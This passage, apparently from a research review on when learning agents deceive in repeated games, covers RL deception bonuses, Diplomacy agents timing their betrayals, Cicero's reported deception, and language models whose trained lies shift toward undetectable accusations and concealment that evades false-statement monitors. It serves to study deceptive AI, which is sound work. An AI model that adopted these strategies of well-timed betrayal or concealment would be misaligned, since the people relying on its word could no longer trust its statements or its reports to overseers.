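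Several differences could explain why one pair of agents settled and the other didn't. Condorelli and Furlan let experimentation fade to zero and had both agents learn gradually, while Calvano and colleagues kept a little experimentation and had the receiver best-respond immediately. The studies also used different numbers of states, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Calvano and colleagues expect less informative messages if the receiver is the slower learner. The sender would then adjust to beliefs that the receiver was about to abandon, and the cycle might become more erratic or collapse into babbling.

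Babbling is an equilibrium even for agents with identical interests, so *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* treats a training run that ends with useless messages as having reached the wrong equilibrium. To fix this, the agents need some way to move to a better equilibrium together, which more powerful optimisation wouldn't give them.

### Several learners at once

Against a single no-regret learner, an optimizer can secure roughly its Stackelberg value by playing one fixed strategy. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that this guarantee can fail with two learners, because they also respond to each other. In the paper's examples, the optimizer has only one action, while one learner chooses Top or Bottom and the other chooses Left or Right.

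| Learners' choices | Each learner's payoff | Optimizer's payoff, first game | Optimizer's payoff, second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top and Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top and Right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom and Left | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Bottom and Right | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The learners do equally well with Top and Left or with Bottom and Right. In the first game, the optimizer's Stackelberg value is 1 under the usual assumption that the learners choose the equilibrium that is best for the optimizer. But if they start with Top and Left, neither has a reason to switch, so they repeat those choices forever with no regret, and the optimizer earns 0.

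Assuming instead that the learners choose the equilibrium that is worst for the optimizer can still overestimate the optimizer's payoff. In the second game, this more pessimistic value is 0, because the optimizer averages 0 in every Nash equilibrium between the learners. But D'Andrea constructs two no-regret learners who cycle through Top and Left, Bottom and Right, and Bottom and Left, which gives the optimizer an average of −⅓ a round. Each learner's moves depend on the other's past moves, so their choices become correlated in a way that a Nash equilibrium doesn't allow.

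The optimizer can still secure a weaker value based on correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by consistently replacing one of its actions with another. D'Andrea proves this for learners with no internal regret, which in the long run amounts to no swap regret. The rule that protects a single learner from deception therefore doesn't ensure that an honest optimizer gets its full Stackelberg value from a group.

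These examples are extreme because an optimizer with one action can't influence anyone. They still show that a deceiver may go wrong if it predicts each listener's reply separately and adds up the gains, because the listeners may be responding mainly to one another.

### Evolution as slow learning

A population can also change its behaviour when no individual learns anything. If animals that follow one strategy leave more offspring, that strategy becomes more common, and the payoffs of all the strategies then shift. Biologists describe the process with the replicator equation,

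dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄),

where xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, πᵢ is its payoff and π̄ is the population's average payoff. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, use this equation to ask when deception can spread.

In their model, pairs of animals meet repeatedly. An animal that cooperates pays a cost c and gives its partner a benefit b. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help them. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it, but cooperators still help them by mistake in a share s of encounters. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they pay a cost d to conceal this, and a cooperator fails to see through them with probability q. A cooperator therefore helps a deceiver in a share

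q + s − qs

of encounters. A rare deceiver among cooperators earns b(q + s − qs) − d, while the cooperators earn b − c.

When b = 1.5, c = 0.5, s = 0.2 and d = 0.2, a deceiver who succeeds with probability 0.8 earns 1.06 while cooperators earn 1, so deception spreads. Once deceivers have replaced all the cooperators, they have nobody left to exploit, and each earns −0.2 because concealment still lowers their payoff. Honest defectors earn 0, so they then replace the deceivers. If deception works only half the time, a deceiver earns 0.7 and deception can't spread.

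Deception can last only if it becomes less effective as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson suggest that cooperators might learn to spot deceivers when they meet more of them, and they set q equal to the share of the population that is not deceptive. With the same costs and benefits, the population can then settle at about 68% cooperators and 32% deceivers, with both types earning about 0.56. If deceivers become more common, cooperators catch more of them and the payoff from deception falls. Honest defectors can't invade this mixture because the cooperators usually refuse to help them.

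Defectors benefit from deception in this model because cooperators choose whom to help. If cooperators helped everyone, a defector would have no reason to spend resources on concealment. McNally and Jackson conclude that the same conditional behaviour that sustains cooperation also favours individuals who can fake cooperation. They predict that species with more forms of cooperation should deceive more often.

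To test this prediction, they compared 24 primate species. They took reports of tactical deception from a 1990 survey of primate researchers and added more recent cases from the literature. Each species got one point for each of three cooperative behaviours it shows: forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. They accounted for the species' evolutionary relationships, relative neocortex size and how much each had been studied.

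More cooperative species had more reports of deception. Among free-ranging animals, each additional form of cooperation went with an increase of 0.96 in log(deception rate + 1) (standard error 0.34, p = 0.010). When McNally and Jackson included captive animals, the increase was 0.72 (standard error 0.23, p = 0.005). Neocortex size had no significant effect in either analysis, although earlier research had linked it to deception.

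The data are weak, as McNally and Jackson acknowledge. Almost all the reports are anecdotes, and observers may be quicker to see deception in species they already consider clever or sociable. The cooperation score records only whether a behaviour occurs, so a species that shares food once a year counts the same as one that does it every day. A correlation across 24 species also can't show that cooperation came first. The survey counted any act likely to mislead another animal to the actor's advantage, but McNally and Jackson think deliberate deception is probably very rare outside our own species, so most of these acts may not have been intended to cause a false belief.

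## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning discover when to deceive?

Condorelli and Furlan's agents received the reward for each message immediately. In a longer game, an agent also has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to a high or low reward. Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

### What makes timing hard to learn

Suppose the buyer detects every lie and then refuses to buy for three rounds. The seller has a bad item and 50 rounds still to come. Lying earns her one sale now but loses her three rounds of honest trade, which would have brought 1.5 sales on average, so she ends up half a sale worse off.

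That loss is hard to detect because her honest sales over 50 rounds vary by chance around an average of 25, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. She would have to play about 400 games with the lie and 400 without it for a difference of half a sale to reach twice its standard error.

A lower discount factor reduces this noise by giving less weight to distant rounds, but it can also hide the loss. At 0.5, the boycott reduces her return by only 0.44, so she learns that lying is worthwhile.

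The usual remedy is a value function, a learned estimate of what the agent will earn from a given situation onwards. With 50 rounds to come, a trusting buyer is worth 25 sales to her and one who has just begun a boycott is worth 23.5. Telling the truth is therefore worth 0 + 25 = 25 and lying is worth 1 + 23.5 = 24.5, so she can compare them without waiting for the game to end. But the value function must depend on the buyer's trust. If it depends only on her stock of goods, it gives 25 in both cases, and lying wrongly appears better, at 1 + 25 = 26.

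Good occasions for a lie are also rare. An agent that starts by tossing a coin to decide whether to lie in each message will tell the truth 19 times and then lie on the twentieth about once in a million games. Its early lies mostly come at bad moments and fail, so training makes it less likely to lie in general. If its chance of lying falls to 1%, and each game offers one occasion when a lie would increase its reward, it will lie on that occasion in only about one game in 100. An agent that learns from reward has to find a plan by chance, whereas an optimizer that knows its opponent's learning rule can calculate one, though the calculation can be very hard.

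### A reward for misleading others

Rewarding an agent for the deception itself is one way around the delay. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, tried this in a game they built called Rescue the General. In its main scenario, Rescue, four blue soldiers know where to find a general, and at least two of them must drag him to the edge of the map. One red soldier must find and shoot him. A green lumberjack's only goal is to harvest trees. Red can see which team the soldiers around it belong to, but blue and green can't.

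Red scores 10 if it kills the general, 5 if time runs out, and −10 if blue rescues him. The players can move and shoot but can't send messages, so red can't lie. It can still deceive, for instance by acting like a lumberjack.

Aitchison and colleagues gave red a bonus for every action that would make an observer less likely to think it was red. The calculation starts from

ρ = π_red(a) / [ π_red(a) · P(red) + π_green(a) · P(green) + π_blue(a) · P(blue) ],

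where π_red(a) is the chance that a red soldier would take action a in this situation, and P(red) is the observer's earlier belief that the soldier is red. Red has to estimate both from the observer's point of view. By Bayes' rule, the observer's new belief is ρ times the old one. The bonus is −log ρ, which is positive when suspicion falls.

As an invented example, suppose the observer initially assigns a probability of 20% to red, 20% to green and 60% to blue.

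| Red's action | Chance that a red, green or blue soldier would do this | ρ | Observer's belief in red | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to a tree | 10%, 70%, 10% | 0.45 | falls to 9% | 0.79 |
| Shoots towards the general | 60%, 5%, 5% | 3.75 | rises to 75% | −1.32 |

Red receives the bonus on the same move as the deception, so it doesn't have to trace a later victory back to that move. The bonus also helps red learn when to deceive, because red gains almost nothing by trying to fool a soldier who already knows its role and generally isn't penalized for acting openly when nobody is around. But the same fall in suspicion earns the same bonus whether it decides the game or makes no difference.

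Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents with the bonus for red and four without it, each for 300 million interactions. They weighted the bonus to supply roughly a quarter of red's reward, so that red would still try to win. To compare the sets, they had each one play against opponents from all eight.

The deception left blue players worse informed than if they had ignored everyone's behaviour. By the end of training, blue players facing a red player trained with the bonus gave other players' true roles an average probability of 0.617, compared with 0.707 when red had no bonus. Using only the number of players on each team would have given them an average of 0.659.

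Red's average score rose from −8.71 without the bonus to −7.21 with it. Red loses 10 points for each rescue, so these scores imply that blue rescued the general in more than nine out of ten games without the bonus and still in more than four out of five with it. The difference was statistically significant but appeared only at the end of training.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may have been worth less in this game than they expected, or that an effective deceptive strategy may have been hard to find.

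The higher score supports the second explanation. The same kind of network could carry out a deceptive strategy that earned more, but training on the game's own rewards never produced it. The first explanation also has some support. Blue teams that trained against deceptive red players took longer to learn a winning strategy but eventually did just as well. Half the opponents in the final comparison had never trained against such a player, so some of red's extra points may have come from surprising them.

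Both explanations could be right, because a small gain is harder to detect in a noisy score. To separate them, one could remove the bonus after training and let red continue learning. If red kept deceiving, the strategy had been hard to find. If it gradually stopped, deception was probably worth little.

The green player did learn to deceive, although it had no bonus either. It acted openly at first and then increasingly hid its role. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that once red began to imitate green, blue became hostile to anyone who looked green, so green had to hide its role to survive. If they are right, green had a much clearer learning signal than red, because green would be shot soon after being mistaken for an enemy, whereas red's disguise helped only if red later found and killed the general.

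### Agreements that agents can break

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and each tries to control more than half of the supply centres. A unit can rarely advance without support from other units, which may belong to rival players. Before each move the players negotiate in private, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises. They then all reveal their orders at the same time.

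In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with neural networks that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. One network proposes moves, and another estimates each player's chance of winning. The researchers froze both networks and added different rules for making and keeping agreements. In one version of the game, two players could agree not to attack each other on the next turn, and in the other they could agree on the exact moves both would make.

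| Agent | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps every agreement | Wins up to 2.49 times as often as agents that can't communicate |
| Simple Deviator | Picks its moves as if it had agreed to nothing | Wins significantly more often than Baseline Negotiators |
| Conditional Deviator | Breaks an agreement whenever its simulations show a gain | Wins two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators |
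| Binary Negotiator | Keeps its word, but stops dealing with anyone who breaks an agreement | Greatly reduces or removes the Conditional Deviator's advantage |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps its word, but turns against anyone who breaks an agreement | Beats Conditional Deviators when Sanctioning Agents are in the majority |

(The figure of 2.49 comes from agreements on exact moves. With agreements not to attack, negotiators won up to 56% more often than silent agents.)

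After a Sanctioning Agent catches player j breaking an agreement, it switches from maximising its own estimated chance of winning, V_i, to maximising V_i − V_j for the rest of the game. It will therefore accept a one-point fall in its own chances if that lowers the offender's by more than a point. Like the buyer's boycott, this punishment also hurts the punisher.

The Conditional Deviator's value network learned to judge positions in games without negotiation, so it ignores whether other players still trust the agent. The agent therefore treats any breach that improves its position on the board as worthwhile. This doesn't hurt it against Baseline Negotiators, who never react. Against Sanctioning Agents, it breaks agreements early for slight gains and then faces opposition for the rest of the game.

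Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which waits for a better moment to break an agreement. Each time it has an agreement, it estimates how much an immediate breach would improve its chance of winning and how strongly the other players could still retaliate. It behaves like a Baseline Negotiator until the first turn when the gain is above one threshold and their ability to retaliate is below another, then plays as a Conditional Deviator from that turn on. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, playing more than 40,000 games with each pair.

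| Best Learned Deviator | Agreements not to attack | Agreements on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of agreements it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Share of games it won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Punishment changed both the number of breaches and their timing. The best deviator almost always kept its word and waited to break it until about four fifths of the game had passed, when the others had fewer turns and units left to punish it with. The seller with a trusting buyer in the ten-round game also waited until near the end.

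It gained very little by waiting. In a seven-player game, winning 1.7% more often than each opponent means winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. The true advantage could be close to zero, because with 40,000 games per pair of thresholds, chance alone can move such a comparison by two or three per cent in either direction, and picking the best of many pairs tends to select pairs that did well by luck.

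The 53% success rate after a breach looks much more impressive partly because the agent breaks its word only when its opponents are already weak, so it would have won many of those games anyway.

Kramár and colleagues compare the Learned Deviator to human players, who sometimes keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. They suggest that the game's design may reward this pattern whoever is playing. However, their agent didn't discover the pattern from scratch, because the researchers had already decided that it should consider the gain and the risk of retaliation, and switch behavior only once. The agent had only two numbers left to learn, and the researchers could judge each pair by the results of whole games, which avoids the credit assignment problem. The experiment is therefore good evidence about when breaking an agreement benefits a player, but much weaker evidence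 that an agent would discover this by itself.

The agent also breaks commitments, but it isn't necessarily lying when it makes them. It negotiates exactly as a Baseline Negotiator does and decides whether to keep an agreement only after making it.

Agents may stop punishing broken agreements if they keep learning. Sanctioning Agents can gain by breaking agreements themselves, or by leaving punishment to others when punishing hurts their own payoff. Kramár and colleagues describe a population of these agents as only close to an equilibrium. They suggest that playing several games against the same opponents, or adding trust and reputation systems, could strengthen the incentive to cooperate.

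### Cicero

In November 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary English. According to USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), it can beat many human players. Cicero combines a language model with a planner that uses reinforcement learning. Its designers wanted it to be largely honest, so they had the language model write messages based on the planner's chosen moves, so that Cicero would offer help only when its plan included giving it.

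This design links a message to Cicero's plan at the time of writing, but the planner can choose a different move later. Cicero can therefore break a promise that was sincere when made.

In a 2024 survey of deception by AI systems, Peter Park and his co-authors described a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. Cicero then told England that it would help defend that sea, and let Germany know once England believed it. Because the plan with Germany came first, they argued, Cicero had not simply changed its mind. This example shows that designing Cicero to be honest did not reliably make it so, but it can't show how often Cicero deceived people or whether it won more games by doing so.

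*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero can win most of its games but concludes that the agent has not mastered communication and persuasion. According to the paper, mastery would require, among other abilities, keeping words and actions consistent and using communication to persuade, deceive and negotiate. Cicero's victories are therefore poor evidence that it had learned when to deceive. Its failure to master deception also doesn't show that training can't teach deception, because its designers were trying to prevent it.

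Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used Cicero's value function to help find lies told by people. The function estimated what each side stood to gain or lose from a proposal. In one example, Austria asks Italy to support its army in Serbia while secretly planning to attack Trieste.

| Question about the proposal | Estimated change in future reward |
|---|---|
| How much does Italy gain by helping, if Austria keeps its word? | 0.054 |
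| How much worse off is Italy after helping, if Austria attacks instead of keeping its word? | 0.102 |
| How much does Austria gain if Italy helps and Austria attacks? | 0.011 |

A classifier then combines these numbers with the wording of the message to judge whether the proposal is deceptive. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that a language model given the same task wrongly flagged many true messages.

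The last row is the kind of estimate a player needs to decide whether a lie is worth telling, but it covers only the immediate gain. If the value function is calculated from the board position, as Kramár's is, Austria would also have to subtract what it loses when Italy stops trusting it.

People seem to lie selectively in this game. In the 12 human games that Wongkamjan and colleagues used, players marked 842 of their 17,289 messages as lies, or about one in twenty.

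### Language models trained in conversation

A change in an agent's average rate of deception can't show that training has changed when it deceives. A seller who lies about one bad item in ten may pick those items at random or choose the most valuable ones. Most experiments that train language models with reinforcement learning measure the rate or the type of deception.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, set out to lower the rate. In their main training task, one model tries to persuade another to come and see a house. The seller knows the house's true features, and the buyer has to learn about them from the conversation. The researchers measure deception by belief misalignment,

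(1/n) × [ distance of the buyer's final beliefs from the truth − distance of the buyer's first beliefs from the truth ],

where n is the number of messages the seller sent. If the house has no garage and the seller's remarks raise the buyer's belief in one from 50% to 90%, the distance grows by 0.4, even if every remark was true. In 60 dialogues rated by people, this measure had a correlation of 0.79 with their judgements, higher than the four alternatives in the study. It doesn't test whether the seller intended to mislead, so it also counts honest misunderstandings.

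The scores below are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. KTO and PPO are training methods that use feedback on whole conversations.

| Seller model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B without further training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| The standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate a filtered set of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarded only for success at the task | 0.40 | 0.44 |
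| KTO, rewarded for success and for low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, rewarded for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced misalignment by 78% compared with the instruction-tuned model. The task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, although Abdulhai and colleagues say that PPO did not significantly sacrifice performance. Honesty may not have caused the drop, because the model trained only for success also scored 0.40. The filtered imitation model kept its full task reward while cutting misalignment by about half.

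The model rewarded only for success is not a good test of whether rewarding success encourages deception. Its misalignment hardly changed, but it also got worse at the task, so it never learned to sell better, whether honestly or deceptively.

Instruction tuning, the standard training that makes a model follow requests, increased deception in some tasks and reduced it in others. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, belief misalignment rose from 0.20 to 0.67 when the model was selling a house and fell from 0.52 to 0.33 when it was giving nutrition advice. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models deceive more where deception helps them succeed. However, the comparison is between different tasks, and the untuned model may have conversed too poorly to mislead a house buyer.

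None of these sellers could learn to protect a reputation, because each conversation was with a naive buyer the seller would never meet again. The measure also gives one number for the whole conversation, so a seller that misled the buyer in the first message could score the same as one that did so in the last.

### Winning as the only reward

Hidden-role games clearly reward deception, because players on the secret side usually have to mislead the others to win. Two studies from 2026 trained language models on such games and reached different conclusions about whether winning is a sufficient training signal.

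In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave a model a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. In Werewolf, where a few hidden wolves try to avoid being voted out, the average reward climbed to 0.88 during training and then fell back to 0.38. In the shorter One Night Werewolf, the average reward ended close to where it started. Zhang and colleagues attribute these unstable results to credit assignment, since the final result is the only feedback on every inference, message and vote in the game.

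Rewards for specific effects worked better. In one experiment, the trained model played the Minion, who knows which player is the werewolf and wins if the werewolf survives the vote. The model earned a reward when the other players voted for an innocent player it had chosen. Between the first 20 training steps and the last 20, that player's share of the votes rose by 28.7 percentage points for one 7-billion-parameter model, by 2.1 for the model that learned least, and by amounts in between for three others. Four repeated runs with one of these models gave gains of 7 to 26 points.

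Another experiment isolated the effect of a single message in the game Avalon, where players vote on which team to send on a mission. The researchers had the other players vote once without seeing the trained model's message and again after reading it. Part of the reward depended on how many votes moved in the intended direction, which gave the model immediate feedback on its message. All five models improved, by 10.6 to 21.3 points. This shows that they became more influential, but not that they lied more, because a player can also change votes by telling the truth.

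*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports much more success with winning as the reward. He, Li and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the moves of stronger models in games that those models had won. They then used reinforcement learning on three hidden-role games against a larger model, Gemma-3-27B. Qwen3-4B's win rate in those games rose from 57% after imitation to 81% after reinforcement learning.

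He and colleagues have the model play the same starting position eight times and compare each result with the other seven. Every turn in a winning game gets the same credit, so a clumsy lie gets as much as the argument that won the vote. If the model wins all eight games, no turn gets any credit. Comparing games with the same starting position removes the luck of the deal, which may help explain why they got better results than Zhang and colleagues. The earlier imitation training may also have helped, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell which mattered.

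He and colleagues used another language model to label what the hidden players said in six games, three of which the model had not trained on.

| Share of the hidden side's speeches | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | After 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses a player it knows to be innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| States some other known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
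| Tells a white lie | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

(The second row leaves out one game, Undercover, in which hidden players copy the other side's descriptions.)

*Learning When to Deceive in Repeated Games* concludes that reinforcement learning changed how the model deceived rather than how much. The model's lies shifted toward accusations that the record of the game couldn't disprove, which were less likely to be detected.

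A similar shift appeared outside the games when He and colleagues tested the model on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. Outright falsehoods fell from 47% of dialogues after imitation to 31% after 240 steps of reinforcement learning, while concealment and evasive answers rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful responses did not change significantly, although a monitor that counted only false statements would have recorded an improvement.

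After reinforcement learning, the hidden side's win rate against Gemma rose from 51.9% to 74.4%, but it stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had never met in training. The other side, which tries to find the hidden players, improved by about 16 points against either opponent. The model may have learned what Gemma in particular would believe, much as Lewis and colleagues' negotiator learned to bargain with a frozen imitator.

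More deception didn't always bring more wins either. Between steps 180 and 240, false accusations became more common, but the hidden side's win rate against Gemma fell to 63.9%. Part of that fall came from Resistance, one of the games the model hadn't trained on. Spies in Resistance can sabotage missions by secretly playing a fail card. At step 180, they played it in 98% of missions and won 52 of 60 games. At step 240, they played it in 60% and won 27. The spies won more often when they sabotaged more, but sabotaging almost every mission shows little sign of choosing when to deceive.

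The clearest change in timing comes from one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Avalon. They trained a model on one role at a time, again with winning as the only reward, and only the Assassin improved steadily. The Assassin is on the evil side, which can fail in the missions and still win if the Assassin correctly identifies Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil. During training, the Assassin's messages became much shorter. It often just agreed with the others during the missions and votes, and saved its effort for naming Merlin at the end. It had learned to stay inconspicuous until then, but the game's rules fixed when it would have to name Merlin.

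## When do language models deceive in repeated games, and does repetition change them?

The agents in the previous section changed because training adjusted their weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds. Language models in repeated games usually play with fixed weights. In each round the model reads a description of the game and some record of earlier rounds, then produces its next message or move. If it behaves differently in a later round, that is because of what it has read or because of chance. Researchers call changes caused by what the model has read in-context adaptation. ERM and the other learners in earlier sections also applied a fixed rule to a growing record. Their rules can be written in one line, but researchers have to infer a language model's rule from its play.

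### A plan, an announcement and an action

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had groups of five language models play six games for ten rounds each. Each group contained copies of one model (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick) or a mix of two. In each round, every model first writes a private plan of what it will do, what it will announce and how it will react to the others. The models then make their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and choose their actions in secret. After seeing everyone's actions and payoffs, every model rates its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5, and it reads those ratings before planning the next round.

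The model's private plan helps distinguish a lie from a change of mind. Shi and colleagues call a broken announcement premeditated if it contradicted the plan that the model then carried out, and impulsive if it matched a plan that the model then abandoned.

The table shows how often each model broke its announcements in groups made up only of its own copies, with its average payoff per round in parentheses. Each entry covers 1,000 decisions.

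| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (2.00) | 26.7% (2.00) | 98.4% (2.99) |
| El Farol | 49.3% (−0.88) | 36.6% (0.71) | 98.6% (0.01) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (1.12) | 53.8% (1.15) | 10.1% (2.05) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (−0.73) | 61.9% (−1.39) | 65.7% (−0.38) |
| Public Goods | 25.5% (5.15) | 19.8% (5.59) | 87.6% (5.38) |
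| Weakest Link | 15.3% (0.62) | 0.0% (5.00) | 25.0% (2.44) |

Each model's honesty depends on the game. Llama kept its word more often than the other models in the Tragedy of the Commons, but less often in every other game.

In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. The cheap dish gives 5 points of enjoyment and adds 2 to the bill, while the expensive dish gives 10 and adds 8. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 5 points and pays only 1.2 more, because the others cover the rest. The expensive dish is therefore always better for the individual, but everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and only 2 if all order the expensive one.

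In this game, GPT and Llama almost always ordered a different dish from the one they announced. The GPTs announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, while the Llamas did the reverse. Because nearly all the Llamas ordered the cheap dish, they earned one and a half times as much as the GPTs. Their false announcements gave them no advantage over one another. A monitor that counted false announcements would have given the Llamas the worst score, although they were the most cooperative group.

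The GPTs' lies didn't mislead their listeners much either. Their average trust in one another was 1.17, where 1 means the other player will definitely defect or lie. They still kept making false announcements for ten rounds. The payoffs didn't discourage this, because in a babbling equilibrium listeners ignore messages, so lying doesn't change what a player earns.

Llama did something similar in El Farol, where going to the bar pays 10 points if at most two of the five players go, and staying home pays nothing. The Llamas announced that they would go and then stayed home. The payoffs imply that only one Llama went in 1,000 decisions, so the group missed out on as many as 20 points in almost every round.

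False promises could also hurt the whole group. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer gets 0, everyone else gets 1 if somebody volunteers, and everyone loses 5 if nobody does. In the first round, almost every Llama and 60% of the Claudes broke their promises. No Llama or Claude volunteered in any of the 20 runs, so every player lost 5. A player who hears several others promise to volunteer has a good reason not to, but if everyone reasons this way, nobody volunteers.

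### How much a private plan can show

In the Diner's Dilemma, 96.6% of GPT's decisions fit the premeditated pattern, which accounts for nearly all of its broken announcements. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 1.3% did, while 27.9% were impulsive. The difference makes sense because the other players' announcements affect the best choice only in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

These figures rest on what the models wrote about themselves. Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action, so they call the result self-reported premeditation. The prompts may also make it more common. They ask for the planned action and the planned announcement separately, which hints to the model that the two may differ. They then show the model its plan again before it announces and before it acts, so a model that tends to continue consistently with earlier text will follow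 its plan.

Comparing a model's plan with its announcement can also misclassify a change of mind as a lie. In 22.0% of its decisions in El Farol, Claude announced something other than what it had planned, then did what it had announced. Shi and colleagues label this pattern "intended deceptive". But Claude would fit the pattern without deceiving anyone if it planned to go, changed its mind after hearing two others say they were going, announced that it would stay home, and stayed home.

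### Ten rounds later

Shi and colleagues describe four patterns over time. The table gives an example of each.

| Pattern | Example | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking stays common | GPT in the Diner's Dilemma | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| It falls quickly | Claude in the Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% |
| It falls gradually | Claude in the Tragedy of the Commons | 95% | 76% | 48% | 41% |
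| It rises | GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% |

Between the first and last rounds, the rate fell by more than ten percentage points in ten of the 18 combinations of model and game, rose by that much in one, and changed little in seven. Announcements therefore became more reliable over the rounds more often than they became less reliable.

More reliable announcements did not always bring more cooperation. After the first round, Claude mostly stopped announcing the cheap dish, but its group still earned 2 points a round, so it was still ordering the expensive dish and now announced it. In the Public Goods game, a group's average payoff is 5 plus half of its average contribution, so the published payoffs can be used to calculate how many of their five tokens the players gave on average.

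| Public Goods | Broken announcements, round 1 → round 10 | Average contribution, round 1 → round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97% → 5% | 0.2 → 0.1 tokens |
| Claude | 100% → 8% | 0 → 2.1 tokens |
| Llama | 89% → 90% | 2.0 → 0.4 tokens |

GPT and Claude became honest at a similar rate, but the GPTs truthfully told each other that they would contribute nothing, while the Claudes contributed more and more. The Llamas contributed less each round, and how often they broke their word did not change.

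Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT's rising rate in the Volunteer's Dilemma shows it learning to exploit other players' willingness to volunteer. If so, it didn't learn to do so profitably. The group's average payoff fell from −0.32 over the first three rounds to −0.90 over the last seven, because too often nobody volunteered. Most of these broken announcements were changes of mind rather than lies, since hardly any contradicted the private plan.

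The experiment can't show whether models wait until the end of the game to lie. The printed prompts never state how many rounds there will be, and those for the first round don't mention later rounds. A model in round one is in effect playing a one-shot game, and a model in round ten has no reason to think its reputation will soon stop mattering.

### When different models play together

To form mixed groups, Shi and colleagues replaced one or two of the five players with a different model. These are the average payoffs in the Diner's Dilemma when the single player announced first.

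| Group | The single player | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama with four GPTs | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama with four Claudes | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One GPT with four Llamas | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| One Claude with four Llamas | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| One Claude with four GPTs | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The GPTs and Claudes almost always ordered the expensive dish among themselves. If they always did so with the Llama too, its losses came from its cheap orders, each of which lost it 3.8 points and gained each of the others 1.2. The payoffs then imply that the Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with the GPTs and 52% with the Claudes.

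Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating an announcement as a commitment and adjusting to it, while GPT and Claude treat it as cheap talk. As support, they point out that Llama did even worse when it announced last, after receiving everyone else's announcements, earning 0.23 with the GPTs and −0.10 with the Claudes.

Other results fit this account less well. When Llama played with copies of itself, it ordered the cheap dish after the others announced the expensive one, so it wasn't copying them. In the group with four Claudes, the Claudes' orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time, while Llama's orders matched theirs only 55% of the time. When two Llamas played with three GPTs, the Llamas did better, scoring 4.38 points to the GPTs' 1.53. The payoffs alone establish that the models' habits combined badly for Llama in most of these groups, but not that Llama was deceived.

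The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. If GPT and Claude had learned over time to exploit Llama, the gaps should have started small and grown.

The largest gaps in the study appeared in El Farol, although Shi and colleagues describe the differences there as minimal in their main text. According to their appendix, one Claude playing with four Llamas earned 7.40 points a round when it announced first and 8.55 when it announced last, while the Llamas earned about 0.04. In their conference abstract, they report the largest gap in the study as 5.00. The Llamas broke 99% of their announcements in these groups, and Claude gave them trust scores close to 1. Such consistently false announcements are as informative as equally consistent true ones, so Claude could go to the bar knowing that the players who said they were going would stay at home.

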